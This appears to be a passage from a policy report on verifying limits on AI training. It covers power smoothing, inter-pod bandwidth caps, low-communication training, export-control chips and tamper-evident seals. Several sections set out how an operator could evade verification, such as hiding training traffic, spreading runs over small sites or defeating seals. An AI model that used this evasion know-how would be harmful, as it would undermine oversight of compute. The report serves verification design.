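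Moving the meter does not help when the chips smooth their own load. Choukse and colleagues describe Firefly, software that fills the quiet phases with extra matrix multiplications. It could hold a GPU at up to its full rated power while slowing training by less than 5%, though it wasted energy and took up server processors. That slowdown is far smaller than the 93% penalty for uneven steps. In the simulation, filling the quiet phases did not hide training at any of the settings tested. Kimpson and colleagues also filled the pauses between steps with bursts of matrix multiplications on one A100, but used those runs only to measure the slowdown. If software like Firefly left no detectable ripple at a large site, the verifier would have to rely on faster signals from individual chips, or on checks that do not use power at all.

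## Cluster tests of bandwidth limits

An operator that smooths its power draw still has to move gradients between pods. In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested on a four-GPU cluster whether this traffic distinguishes training from inference.

### Four GPUs on two servers

The cluster consisted of two servers from Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two Nvidia A100s. A single network cable connected the servers and could carry 12.5 GB/s each way. A small program on each server read the network counters every 15 seconds, and the graphs show five-minute averages.

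Sarbakysh and Moskvin fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and a 3.7-billion-parameter Mixtral, a language model that uses only some of its weights for each token. The servers exchanged 2 to 3 GB/s on average during fine-tuning. When Llama 2 70B answered written questions, the traffic was about 10 KB/s, at least 100,000 times less.

That ratio depends on the set-up. The training runs split the weights across all four GPUs, so the servers had to fetch each other's weights at every step as well as exchange gradients. Pods that each hold a full copy of the model would exchange only gradients. The inference load was also light, at one request every two seconds in the comparison between text and images. A busy service would produce far more traffic.

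Generating images takes more bandwidth than generating text, and traffic peaked at about 700 KB/s for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Five-second video clips caused less traffic because each clip takes much longer to compute. All of this traffic stayed below the proposed cap of 1 MB/s, but if every pair of GPUs in a 72-GPU pod generated images at the 700 KB/s peak, the pod would need about 25 MB/s.

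*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from the verification company Lucid Computing, supports this concern. Lucid estimates that a 72-GPU rack would take in 5 to 6 MB/s when reading text at full speed, including network protocol overhead, and 30 to 60 MB/s when many of its prompts contain images. It therefore recommends a cap of 125 MB/s, 125 times the 1 MB/s limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin would let the operator negotiate a higher limit if it can show that its honest work needs one. A verifier could also put image services in separate pods with their own cap.

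### What a software monitor can establish

In the proposed procedure, the operator installs a monitoring program supplied by the verifier, then confirms that it covers every link between servers and that nobody has altered the readings. The operator therefore controls the machine that takes the measurements, the program that reports them and the database that stores them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable". Their own monitor covered only the main network port and the connections inside each server, not the separate networks administrators use to manage machines.

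Attestation by a security chip would make false reports harder, but it normally relies on public-key signatures. Without attestation, the test shows only that the two kinds of work produce very different traffic when the operator reports honestly, so low reported traffic does not rule out training.

The software is still useful when both sides want to cooperate. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that it would take a few person-weeks to install, and they suggest it as a confidence-building measure within one country. Companies could start by using it voluntarily and later move to equipment the verifier controls.

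### A limiter on a separate processor

A limiter outside the server's own software would remove the simplest way to falsify the readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo Design, the firm that hosted the GPU in the supply-current studies, built a prototype that limits traffic at each server tray. The prototype uses a data processing unit (DPU), which is a programmable network processor with its own memory and computing cores. The DPU handles traffic before it reaches the server's main processor.

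Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports a test of a DPU computing a hash of everything that crosses a link. It reached about 162 gigabits per second on a link that carries 400. Hashing is harder than limiting bandwidth, which only requires counting and delaying packets, so this result is not a reason to doubt the limiter.

The device itself needs protection. The DPU that Amodo tested runs Linux, so the verifier would have to control its software. The verifier would also have to prevent the operator from swapping the device and check that no other link leaves the tray.

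Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the prototype a success but report no measured speeds and no test against a dishonest operator. According to *Fides*, an open-source project that simulates similar checks in software, Amodo's own status review lists work on new network taps and bandwidth limits as "not started". The review may refer to deployable equipment rather than a laboratory prototype, but either way the limiter is at an early stage.

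### Training that rarely synchronises

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested DiLoCo, a training method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. In DiLoCo, copies of a model train separately for many steps and then average the changes to their weights. When the servers exchanged these changes once every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB.

The monitor still detected the run because each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 MB/s. Spreading the traffic out evenly would not have hidden the run. The ordinary run took roughly 83 minutes to send 10 TB at 2 GB/s. If the DiLoCo run lasted as long, its traffic averaged about 20 MB/s, 20 times the proposed cap.

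However, the test did not compress the exchanges. The largest published low-communication run compressed its exchanges 146-fold, and the same compression here would bring the average below 0.3 MB/s. For such a small cluster, 1 MB/s is a loose limit, since the honest text service needed only 10 KB/s. A verifier would have to base the limit for each kind of pod on that kind's honest traffic.

An enforced cap would also delay a small run without preventing it. At 1 MB/s, sending the ordinary run's 10 TB would take about 116 days, but the DiLoCo run's 100 GB would take only 28 hours.

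### The record so far

Prime Intellect cut the traffic between copies of its 10-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1 about 400-fold when training it in 2024. According to Lucid Computing, the chips used in that run sustained 36–41% of their peak speed, nearly the same as the 38–43% that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B in an ordinary data centre.

Covenant-72B (2026) is much larger, with 72.7 billion parameters. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, describes it as the largest published run based on DiLoCo. The 146-fold compression caused a negligible loss of quality, and the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing. That share depends on link speed as well as the method, so a verifier cannot infer from it how the run would have gone under a strict bandwidth cap. Although it trained on substantially fewer tokens, the finished model matched Llama 2 70B,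 which Meta released in 2023.

The run used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a twentieth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act and an eightieth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. No published low-communication run has come close to the size that current rules are meant to cover. The older SWARM method, which splits a model's layers between machines, worked over links slower than 25 MB/s, but the model had only one billion distinct parameters.

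Ansari warns that if distributed training continues to scale, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. He regards this as the strongest sceptical argument against compute governance as a whole. The argument is weaker against a bandwidth cap in a declared data centre, because the verifier there controls the cables.

### Simulated runs on small clusters

Rahman simulated an operator who avoids registration by spreading a training run over many small sites. Each site has at most the computing speed of 16 Nvidia H100s, the registration limit in the 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence. In the main scenario, the sites communicate at 100 megabits per second, similar to a home internet connection, and training can last about two years.

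The simulation starts with the number of operations the chips perform and multiplies it by an efficiency factor for each source of waste. For a model with 250 billion parameters, exchanging changes only every 50 steps keeps about 91% of the efficiency, and compressing them 150-fold keeps 99% of what remains. The largest loss comes from averaging many copies of the model that have learned in different directions. This factor falls from 0.90 with few copies to 0.15 in the worst case. A final factor, used only for measuring quality, accounts for each site's small memory, which forces the operator to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient.

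The cheapest configuration that reaches the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations uses 34 sites with 16 Nvidia GH200 accelerators each. Together they perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, but distributed training is inefficient, so this is equivalent to 10²⁵ in a single data centre. The model is also smaller than ideal, which makes it only about as good as one trained efficiently with 6.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The hardware costs about $31 million, roughly three times as much as for ordinary training.

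A run of 10²⁴ operations would cost $1.6 million, and one of 10²⁶ would cost $3.8 billion. The second figure is very uncertain because Rahman took the efficiency factors from experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters. The 10²⁶ configuration uses 4,706 sites in groups of two, so the simulation extrapolates to about 150 times as many copies.

Rahman concludes that caps on internet connections would not stop such an operator, because a regulator cannot audit every broadband customer and a faster connection costs little compared with the chips. Scher and Thiergart had already warned that governments might have to monitor quite small data centres for this reason. Rahman recommends tracking chips and setting a registration threshold for memory as well as speed. Fifty older A100s have about the same speed as 16 H100s but more than three times the memory (4,000 GB against 1,280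 GB), so a threshold based on speed alone lets the operator choose the chips that hold the largest model. *The Closing Window* (2026) also suggests a memory limit for unmonitored clusters. If that were not enough, regulators could lower the size at which monitoring begins, though this would require more intrusive tracking.

### Four possible caps

The simulation also helps in judging caps inside declared data centres, because it shows how overhead grows as links get slower. The table below combines its results with a separate calculation for two models, one the size of Covenant-72B and one the size of DeepSeek-R1. The calculation assumes that each pod works alone for 100 steps of ten seconds, then stops while the copies of the model exchange their changes. If Covenant's 146-fold compression is measured against the usual four bytes per number, each exchange is about 2 GB for the smaller model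 and 18 GB for the larger one.

| Cap per pod, each way | Slowdown, 72.7 billion parameters | Slowdown, 671 billion parameters | Simulated hardware cost of 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 KB/s | 17-fold | 148-fold | Not simulated |
| 1 MB/s | 3-fold | 19-fold | $2.8 billion (at 1.25 MB/s) |
| 12.5 MB/s | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold | $31 million |
| 125 MB/s | 1.02-fold | 1.15-fold | $13 million |

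The slowdowns assume that a pod receives no more data than it sends. Some compression methods send only the largest changes, and these differ from pod to pod, so the combined update would be larger than what each pod sends and the slowdown would be worse. Waiting 500 steps between exchanges would reduce the slowdown at 1 MB/s to about 1.4-fold for the smaller model and 4.7-fold for the larger one, but the copies would drift further apart.

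At 125 KB/s, training across pods becomes impractical for very large models and slow for medium-sized ones. A 72-GPU pod could still serve text if the operator compressed the text well, but it could not run a busy image service. A cap of 1 MB/s leaves more room for text. It would stretch a three-month run of the larger model to nearly five years, but the smaller model's run to only nine months, which a determined state might accept.

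The costs in the last column come from clusters of 16 chips, and Rahman found that costs rise much more slowly with larger clusters. The $2.8 billion figure therefore probably overstates what an operator with 72-GPU pods would pay. It also depends on 1,541 copies training together, far more than in the experiments behind the simulation.

At 12.5 MB/s, low-communication training of the larger model would still take 2.5 times as long, but at 125 MB/s the cap would hardly slow either model. Lucid's proposal of 125 MB/s therefore relies on two other measures. Each pod gets only enough memory to run the largest permitted model, and a router sends every incoming request to a random pod, so pods cannot easily pass data to each other.

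Lucid considers an operator who wants to train a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times its estimate for the largest current models. The model and its training data structures would take up at least 16 racks, even using the slower memory on the server processors. Each token would cross the 15 boundaries between racks once forward and once backward, carrying 32 KB per crossing. Without the restrictions, a rack's share of the computing is 12,000 tokens per second, which would require 11.8 GB/s, or 94 times the cap. Random routing wastes 15 of every 16 deliveries, so training would be about 1,500 times slower, or about 370 times slower with fourfold compression.

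Lucid generated these estimates with an AI research tool and has not yet built or attacked the system. It also found that the slowdown could fall to 25-fold if the operator chose which pods share a router, so it proposes that auditors assign pods to routers at random. The system would somewhat inconvenience honest developers, who would have to move web searches and code that a model runs outside the pods.

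The design is less effective against models of today's size. By Lucid's memory figures, one rack could hold everything needed to train a model with 0.8 to 1.7 trillion parameters, more than DeepSeek-R1 has. Lucid excludes such models from its estimates but expects the cap and the router to stop operators from training them efficiently across many pods. That seems doubtful for low-communication training, because the cap is loose enough to allow it and random routing mainly wastes data meant for a particular pod, whereas every copy of the model can use the averaged changes.

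### Training with little traffic

To detect training inside a single pod, a verifier would need another check, such as the supply-current sensors or a tap that reads the content of the traffic. According to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, analysing intercepted content could in principle expose unreported training even within one rack.

Reinforcement learning and LoRA are harder to restrict with bandwidth limits because they can use many pods with little traffic between them. The cluster test covered neither. Rahman considers reinforcement learning and fine-tuning easier to distribute than initial training.

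In reinforcement learning, some pods generate attempts at tasks using a copy of the model. At 1 MB/s, each new copy of DeepSeek-R1's weights would take about 15 days to reach these pods, so they would use an outdated model most of the time. A bandwidth cap would therefore still slow reinforcement learning that changes every weight of a large model.

LoRA removes most of this obstacle. If the trained values amounted to 1% of the model's weights, for example, an update for DeepSeek-R1 would be 13.4 GB and take 3.7 hours to transfer at 1 MB/s. At 0.1%, it would take 22 minutes. The pods could receive several updates a day within the cap, and compression would allow more.

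The verifier could not ban such updates outright, because many honest services load small sets of LoRA values to adapt one model to different customers, and Lucid expects its pods to support this. The verifier could require operators to declare each set and could limit how often they change, but a device that only counts bytes cannot enforce rules about content. The supply-current detectors also performed worst on LoRA mixed with inference, so adding them to a bandwidth cap would not fully close this gap.

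## The market record of chips sold with built-in limits

Since 2022 Nvidia has designed several versions of its data-centre chips to fall just below the limits in US export rules, and companies in China have bought hundreds of thousands of these deliberately slowed accelerators. The sales serve as a natural experiment in hardware limits, because the buyers had strong reasons to get as much computing as possible out of the chips. Nobody has yet run a commercial data centre under the bandwidth caps that verification researchers propose.

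### How a maker slows a chip

Chipmakers routinely switch off parts of their products. Large chips often contain defects, so the maker tests each one and disables some of its processing units, usually by blowing fuses. Nvidia's H100, for example, has 144 processing units on the chip, but only 132 are enabled in the finished product. To make an export version, the maker can use the same step to disable working units or links.

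Buyers can hardly ever restore a missing or disconnected link, just as they can hardly ever remove a hard-wired bandwidth cap. But some fuses only store a setting that firmware reads when the chip starts, so those limits are only as strong as the firmware.

Firmware limits are easier to reverse. Some firms already offer licences that let them switch off certain features of a chip remotely, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. CNAS also warns that makers do not typically design commercial protections to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

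Nvidia gave few details of how it slowed its first export chip, the A800, but said that buyers could not program it to exceed the legal limit. It appears to have removed or disabled four of the links in the A100, the chip on which the A800 was based. The A100 has 12 links of 50 GB/s each, and the A800's total of 400 GB/s equals eight of them.

### Chips designed to fit a threshold

The first US rule, in October 2022, required a licence only for chips that reached both of two thresholds. The chip's trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number, had to be at least 4,800. Its total data transfer rate over all connections to other chips, counting both directions, had to be at least 600 GB/s. The A100 just met both, at 4,992 and 600 GB/s.

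Nvidia therefore had to reduce only one of the two figures, and it chose the speed of the links between chips. The A800 and H800 computed as fast as the A100 and H100 in the number formats that AI training uses.

| Chip | Rule it had to satisfy | Reduced figure | Same figure in the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 (2022) | October 2022: under 600 GB/s | Links: 400 GB/s | A100: 600 GB/s |
| H800 (2023) | October 2022: under 600 GB/s | Links: 400 GB/s | H100: 900 GB/s |
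| H20 (2024) | October 2023: arithmetic score under 2,400 | Arithmetic: 2,368 | H100: about 15,800 |
| H200 (licensable since January 2026) | Arithmetic score under 21,000, memory under 6,500 GB/s | None | Not applicable |

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that writes these rules, replaced the thresholds a year later. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the new rules as closing loopholes. They dropped link speed as a criterion, so a chip with an arithmetic score of 4,800 or more now needed a licence however slow its links were. This ended unlicensed sales of the A800 and H800.

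The 2023 rule also introduced performance density, the arithmetic score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have combined many small chips that each stayed under the threshold. For instance, a chip that scores 2,000 on 300 square millimetres needs a licence because its score is above 1,600 and its density, 6.7, is above 5.92. Larger, less dense chips could score somewhat higher before any restriction applied.

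Nvidia designed its chips as close to the new thresholds as it had to the old ones. The H20's score was about 1% below 2,400, the level at which a chip of its density would have needed a licence or prior notice to the government. The smaller L20 had a density of about 3.1, just under the threshold of 3.2, and the L2, also smaller, had a score of 1,544, under the threshold of 1,600.

Because link speed no longer counted, the H20 returned to the H100's full 900 GB/s. Its memory was also faster than the H100's, at 4.0 TB/s against 3.35. Fast memory is especially useful for inference, because a chip must reread the model's weights for each step of a reply, and its arithmetic units often wait for them. The H20 could therefore serve models well despite having about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed.

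In December 2024 the US began to control high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an accelerator, as a separate item, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, along with any chip that matched its memory speed or link speed. This made link speed a criterion again, 18 months after the government had dropped it.

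### The rules in late 2026

The policy for China no longer depends on a specially slowed chip. Since 15 January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has let officials consider licences case by case for chips with an arithmetic score below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Officials normally refused these licences before. The rule names Nvidia's H200, an ordinary commercial product with the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and nearly seven times that of the H20. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler defended the change in a bureau press release, arguing that controls should evolve with technology.

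Exporters must report the chip's link speed, but the rule sets no ceiling on it. They must also explain any change in a chip model's specifications since its launch. An independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample it selects from every shipment to confirm that arithmetic, memory and link speed do not exceed the figures in the application. For each product, the total arithmetic capacity sold to China may not exceed half of what the maker has sold to US customers.

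In November the government shifted its focus from chip speed to cluster size. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips going to any data centre worldwide that provides a large amount of remote computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined arithmetic score of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s. Running at 40% of peak speed for a year, they would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the training threshold in the EU's AI Act.

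Splitting the computing between buildings does not avoid the threshold, because the rule adds up the computing at networked sites. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the rule's main changes, which include licence requirements for several more countries but no new performance thresholds for chips.

This is a legal cap on cluster size, similar in aim to the fixed set, but no device enforces it. Exporters must find out who a data centre's customers are. If the data centre does not provide enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use.

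The market for slowed or licensed chips has shrunk. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but then said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping them. Its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred from sale there.

### Training DeepSeek-V3 on slowed links

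The best evidence on how a moderate cut in link speed affects training comes from DeepSeek-V3, the 671-billion-parameter model from which DeepSeek later made R1. DeepSeek reported training it on 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.79 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days if every chip ran throughout. When it was released in December 2024, the model was among the best openly available.

DeepSeek adapted both its model and its software to the H800. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised sub-networks, or experts. Different chips hold different experts, so tokens must be sent between chips. DeepSeek limited each token to experts in at most four servers and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15%, to manage the traffic. Training on H100s would have required some of this work too. Nobody has measured how much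 the H800's slower links hindered training, because DeepSeek did not train the same model on H100s.

DeepSeek's account of its hardware has some independent support. Before training starts, software fills a model's weights with pseudo-random numbers. The number of processing units on the chip affects which value each weight gets, and a few of these initial values survive training. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, uses the surviving values to identify the hardware. According to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values in DeepSeek-V3, while a newer B300 could not.

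This supports the claim that DeepSeek used chips of the H100's generation, called Hopper, but not that it used the slowed version, the H800. The H800 has the same number of processing units as the H100, and Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* points out that the method cannot distinguish cards that differ only in other respects, such as memory speed. The method also identifies the chip that created the initial weights, which may not be the chip that did the training.

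If DeepSeek's account is right, a 2.25-fold cut in link speed did not prevent large-scale training. The caps proposed for governance are far lower and apply to a different link. Nvidia slowed the links between chips inside a server, but traffic between servers went through separate network cards. DeepSeek gave each GPU a card that could carry 50 GB/s each way, so a pod of 72 such GPUs could exchange 3,600 GB/s each way with the rest of the cluster.

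| Limit | Where it applies | Speed before and after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | Between chips in one server | 900 to 400 GB/s, both directions together | 2.25-fold |
| Lucid Computing's cap | Between pods | 3,600 GB/s to 125 MB/s | 29,000-fold |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin's cap | Between pods | 3,600 GB/s to 1 MB/s | 3.6 million-fold |
| Scher and Thiergart's cap | Between pods | 3,600 GB/s to 125 KB/s | 29 million-fold |

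DeepSeek's cluster had more capacity between servers than data-parallel training needs. The earlier calculation gave a requirement of 134 GB/s for a model of this size, and the caps are still between 1,100 and 1.1 million times too slow to meet it. DeepSeek's success is therefore a poor argument against the caps, though it is a good one against limits that slow communication only two- or threefold, because skilled engineers can recover much of that loss in software.

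A limit on one product also loses its effect when buyers can use another. DePue found that six models that Chinese companies have released since April 2026, including DeepSeek's latest, match Blackwell chips, which the US has never allowed Nvidia to sell in China. He could not determine where the chips were. Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese companies could apparently rent them abroad legally at the time, and the November rule now restricts such rentals.

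### A firmware limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has also sold chips with a limit that depended on firmware. In February 2021 it began selling gaming cards that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum at about half speed, because it wanted miners to leave the cards to gamers. It said that a check involving the driver, the chip and the firmware would prevent buyers from removing the limit. By May 2022, miners could use the cards at full speed.

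The limiter had a harder task than a bandwidth cap would have, because it had to recognise one kind of computing and leave everything else unaffected, while a cap would only have to count bytes. Like the limiter, though, a firmware cap would run on a machine the buyer owns.

### Limits that nobody checked after the sale

Nobody appears to have shown publicly that an A800 or H800 can regain its missing link speed. Together with the mining cards, this fits the expectation that limits in circuits last longer than limits in firmware. The comparison is weak, though, because buyers had different incentives. Miners who removed the limit earned more and had no reason to hide it. A company with H800s could make up for slow links with better software, use other chips, or keep quiet about any modification that worked.

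US officials also had no routine way to notice a modification. Export rules classify a chip when it leaves the country, and the January 2026 laboratory test happens before shipment. A verifier would need to know whether the limit still held years later, in a building the operator controls. It could adapt the laboratory test by periodically taking random chips from the operator's racks and measuring their links, without relying on any signature from the chips. The test would have to cover every connection on the chip, as the US definition of link speed does.

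No export version confined chips to a fixed set. The H800 had slower links between neighbouring chips but no limit on cluster size, which is roughly the reverse of what a governance cap requires. The US government asked for something closer to such a cap in October 2023. According to CNAS, it invited proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models and suggested that it might exempt such chips from the controls. In December 2024 CNAS still considered such mechanisms underexplored for AI accelerators.

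The export record also shows the drawback of permanent limits. Washington has changed the chip metrics it controls several times since 2022, but the H800s that Nvidia delivered in 2023 still have the link speed chosen to meet the rule then in force. A governance cap set in fuses would be just as fixed, even if training methods came to need a tenth as much traffic between chips. CNAS would prefer limits that the exporter can update after the sale, but these would again depend on signed firmware.

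## Attack tests on seals and tamper-evident enclosures

Bandwidth limiters, power meters and disconnected power cables sit in buildings that the operator controls, so the verifier needs a way to learn whether anyone has opened or moved them between visits. Inspectors have long used seals for this. A team at Los Alamos and later Argonne, two US national laboratories, spent nearly two decades testing how easily people could get past seals.

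### Resisting, showing and responding to tampering

A lock resists tampering by taking time and effort to defeat, while a seal only leaves evidence that somebody got in. Roger Johnston, who led the Los Alamos team, objects in *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006) to calling seals "tamper-proof", because a good seal breaks easily and is hard to repair. Some enclosures also respond when they detect an intrusion, for example by erasing secret keys or destroying the chip inside.

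*Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) argues that a burglar alarm, which reports a break-in at once, is worth paying for only if someone can respond immediately. A verifier looking for undeclared training can often wait, because a large training run takes weeks or months and evidence of a break-in found at the next visit may come soon enough. Such evidence would not be enough against a state that broke an agreement openly, since a seal cannot stop a breach.

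### How seals work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has used a small copper and brass seal since the 1960s. An inspector passes a wire through a container's closure and snaps the seal's cap onto its base to hold the ends. According to the IAEA, the inside surfaces of the cap and base carry unique markings. At a later visit, the inspector replaces the seal and takes the old one to headquarters. Staff there compare its markings with the originals, so the IAEA learns the result only after the inspector has left the site.

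Inspectors can check the IAEA's COBRA seal on the spot. Its loop is a cable made of many optical fibres, and closing the seal cuts some of them at random. A camera then records the pattern of light sent through the cable. If someone cuts the cable or fits a different one, the pattern at the next inspection should not match the stored image. The IAEA uses about 2,000 of these seals a year, usually with metal caps.

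When clear resin mixed with glitter hardens over a screw or joint, it fixes the flakes in a pattern that nobody can reproduce, including the person who applied it. If the seal is undisturbed, a later photograph should match the first one flake for flake.

The agency has also adopted a new passive seal that inspectors can check in the field. Nuclear Engineering International describes a reader with a special lens and light that takes three photographs when the inspector attaches the seal and compares them with later ones. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories have tried to reduce the need for close comparison. Their prototype contains a material that "bruises" visibly when someone tampers with it, according to DSIAC, a US defence information centre.

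Seals like these can be strictly physical if the verifier keeps its own copy of the reference photographs and brings it to the site. Electronic seals that sign their readings depend on cryptography.

### The Los Alamos tests

The team defined defeating a seal as opening it and then repairing or replacing it so that the usual inspection finds nothing wrong. Tearing a seal off doesn't count, because the inspector would notice.

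*Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, an early paper by Johnston and Garcia, covered 94 kinds of seal, and the team defeated every one. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reported that the team had demonstrated 289 attacks and had again defeated every seal. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) gives the fullest results, describing 393 attacks on 244 kinds of seal. The table shows the fastest attack on each kind.

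| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same kind | $0.62 | $0.09 |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

A practised person working alone could defeat any of the 244 seals in about 30 minutes or less. Practising an attack often took much longer than devising it. Half of the seals protected something critical, and 46 were in use for nuclear safeguards.

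Price was a poor guide to security. Each extra dollar in a seal's price added only 0.3 seconds to the average attack time. Electronic seals were not much more secure than cheap mechanical ones, partly because inspectors trusted the electronic reader even when the seal was obviously damaged.

The evidence that these attacks would fool real inspectors is weaker than the total suggests, because the team tried only about 55 of the 393 on inspectors who were looking for them. It tested 7% in blind trials with the people who used or inspected the seals, and another 7% in informal trials. For 22%, it demonstrated the attack and the users agreed it would work. For 30%, a briefing alone convinced them. The team judged the remaining 34% from its own experience because it had no users to ask.

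Johnston also reported that 60% of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures and another 27% had feasible ones that were harder or more expensive. Most of the countermeasures changed how people installed and inspected the seal, with little or no change to the seal itself. For example, inspectors could compare the seal with a genuine one, which most of them did not have. He recommended training inspectors on the most likely attacks, using samples of attacked seals.

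The 60% is the share of attacks that have an easy countermeasure, not a measured detection rate for trained inspectors, which a verifier would need to calculate its chance of catching a cheat. Training is also rare. Johnston and colleagues found that seal users almost never adopted even simple improvements, and Johnston wrote that few were willing to make the effort, even where security mattered most.

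The earlier paper *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management* (Johnston, 2001) similarly concluded that most existing seals were highly vulnerable and few seemed designed for disarmament, but that better seals or procedures could change this.

### People and machines as judges

General expertise does not seem to replace specific training. At a 2006 conference on seals, 72 tamper-detection experts tried to identify which food and drug packages had been tampered with. An undergraduate had prepared the packages with ordinary materials, and the experts did no better than guessing. This result may not apply to treaty inspections, though, because consumer packaging is cheaply made and a treaty inspector would normally have a reference image.

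In another test, volunteers tried to distinguish genuine clay seal impressions, like those that ancient officials used, from forgeries. They were wrong nearly a third of the time, and they called far too many impressions fake even though they knew that forgeries were a small minority. The forgeries were on average 7.5% or 9.5% smaller than the originals, depending on the material, but the volunteers had not been told what to look for.

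A program that measured each impression against a stored image could detect a difference of that size, which is a good reason to use software to compare photographs of fibre-optic or glitter seals. But the software needs testing on both deliberate forgeries and genuine seals that have aged, collected dust or been photographed at a slightly different angle. Its threshold has to be strict enough to reject good copies without flagging too many genuine seals. The experience with electronic readers also suggests that inspectors should still examine each seal themselves.

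### Storing the evidence that nothing has happened

Johnston traced the weakness of ordinary seals to their need to preserve the signs of a break-in until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide them. His team therefore built "anti-evidence" seals, which store a secret that shows nobody has opened them and erase it when someone does. Opening one leaves no evidence to hide, and the intruder would have to guess the erased secret to fake an intact seal. If the secret is two bytes long, a guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right.

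One prototype, the Time Trap, sits inside the container. When somebody opens the container, the device displays the time and a two-letter code calculated from the time and a secret key, then erases the key. An inspector with a copy of the key can check the code. The inspector has to report the code to headquarters, which also proves that the inspection took place. The parts cost less than $8.

Seals of this kind use a shared secret and no public key, so they could still work if public-key cryptography were broken, although they would not be strictly physical. These were prototypes built by the same team that had criticised other seals. Johnston and Warner listed battery life, reliability, false alarms and control of the secret keys among the unsolved problems, and said that nobody was interested in better seals.

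### What a seal in a data centre would prove

The IAEA also seals its own equipment, including surveillance cameras. A verifier could likewise seal its meters and network devices, and some of the operator's hardware.

| Place of the seal | What an intact seal supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rack | Nobody has added, removed or swapped chips inside | What the chips compute, and whether there is another way in |
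| Unused link port | Nobody has plugged in an extra cable | What passes through the ports in use |
| Power meter | Nobody has opened the meter or moved its sensor | Whether the site has another source of power |
| Server | Nobody has replaced a chip, card or internal cable | Whether the operator has changed the software |
| Disconnected power cable | The chips have stayed unplugged | Whether someone has moved the chips or fed them another way |

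In most of these uses, seals support another measure. For instance, a limiter that caps traffic at 1 MB/s is useful only if the operator cannot bypass it, and sealed ports help establish that. Seals cannot show which model ran, because software can change without anyone opening the server.

### The flexHEG enclosure

In *Part II* of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose a secure enclosure around accelerators. A small "guarantee processor" inside the enclosure monitors the accelerator's work and issues signed certificates that the work followed agreed rules. The enclosure protects the processor and its secret keys from the operator.

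An enclosure that only shows tampering is enough if the verifier just wants to check past use, since an inspection can reveal that the operator interfered with many devices. If the operator promises to follow rules in future, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator permanently before anyone can remove the controls. This requires sensors, such as a conductive mesh in the wall whose electrical properties change when it breaks, and a battery to power them.

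An intermediate design derives the secret key from physical irregularities in the enclosure. Damage to the wall would change those irregularities and destroy the key, so the device could no longer sign certificates. It would not need a battery, but deriving the key might take seconds, whereas active sensors respond in milliseconds.

The closest existing products are small modules that protect cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne count four with the highest rating under the US standard FIPS 140, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken these four, although an older IBM device did fail. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, and they find it difficult to estimate the cost of defeating each device.

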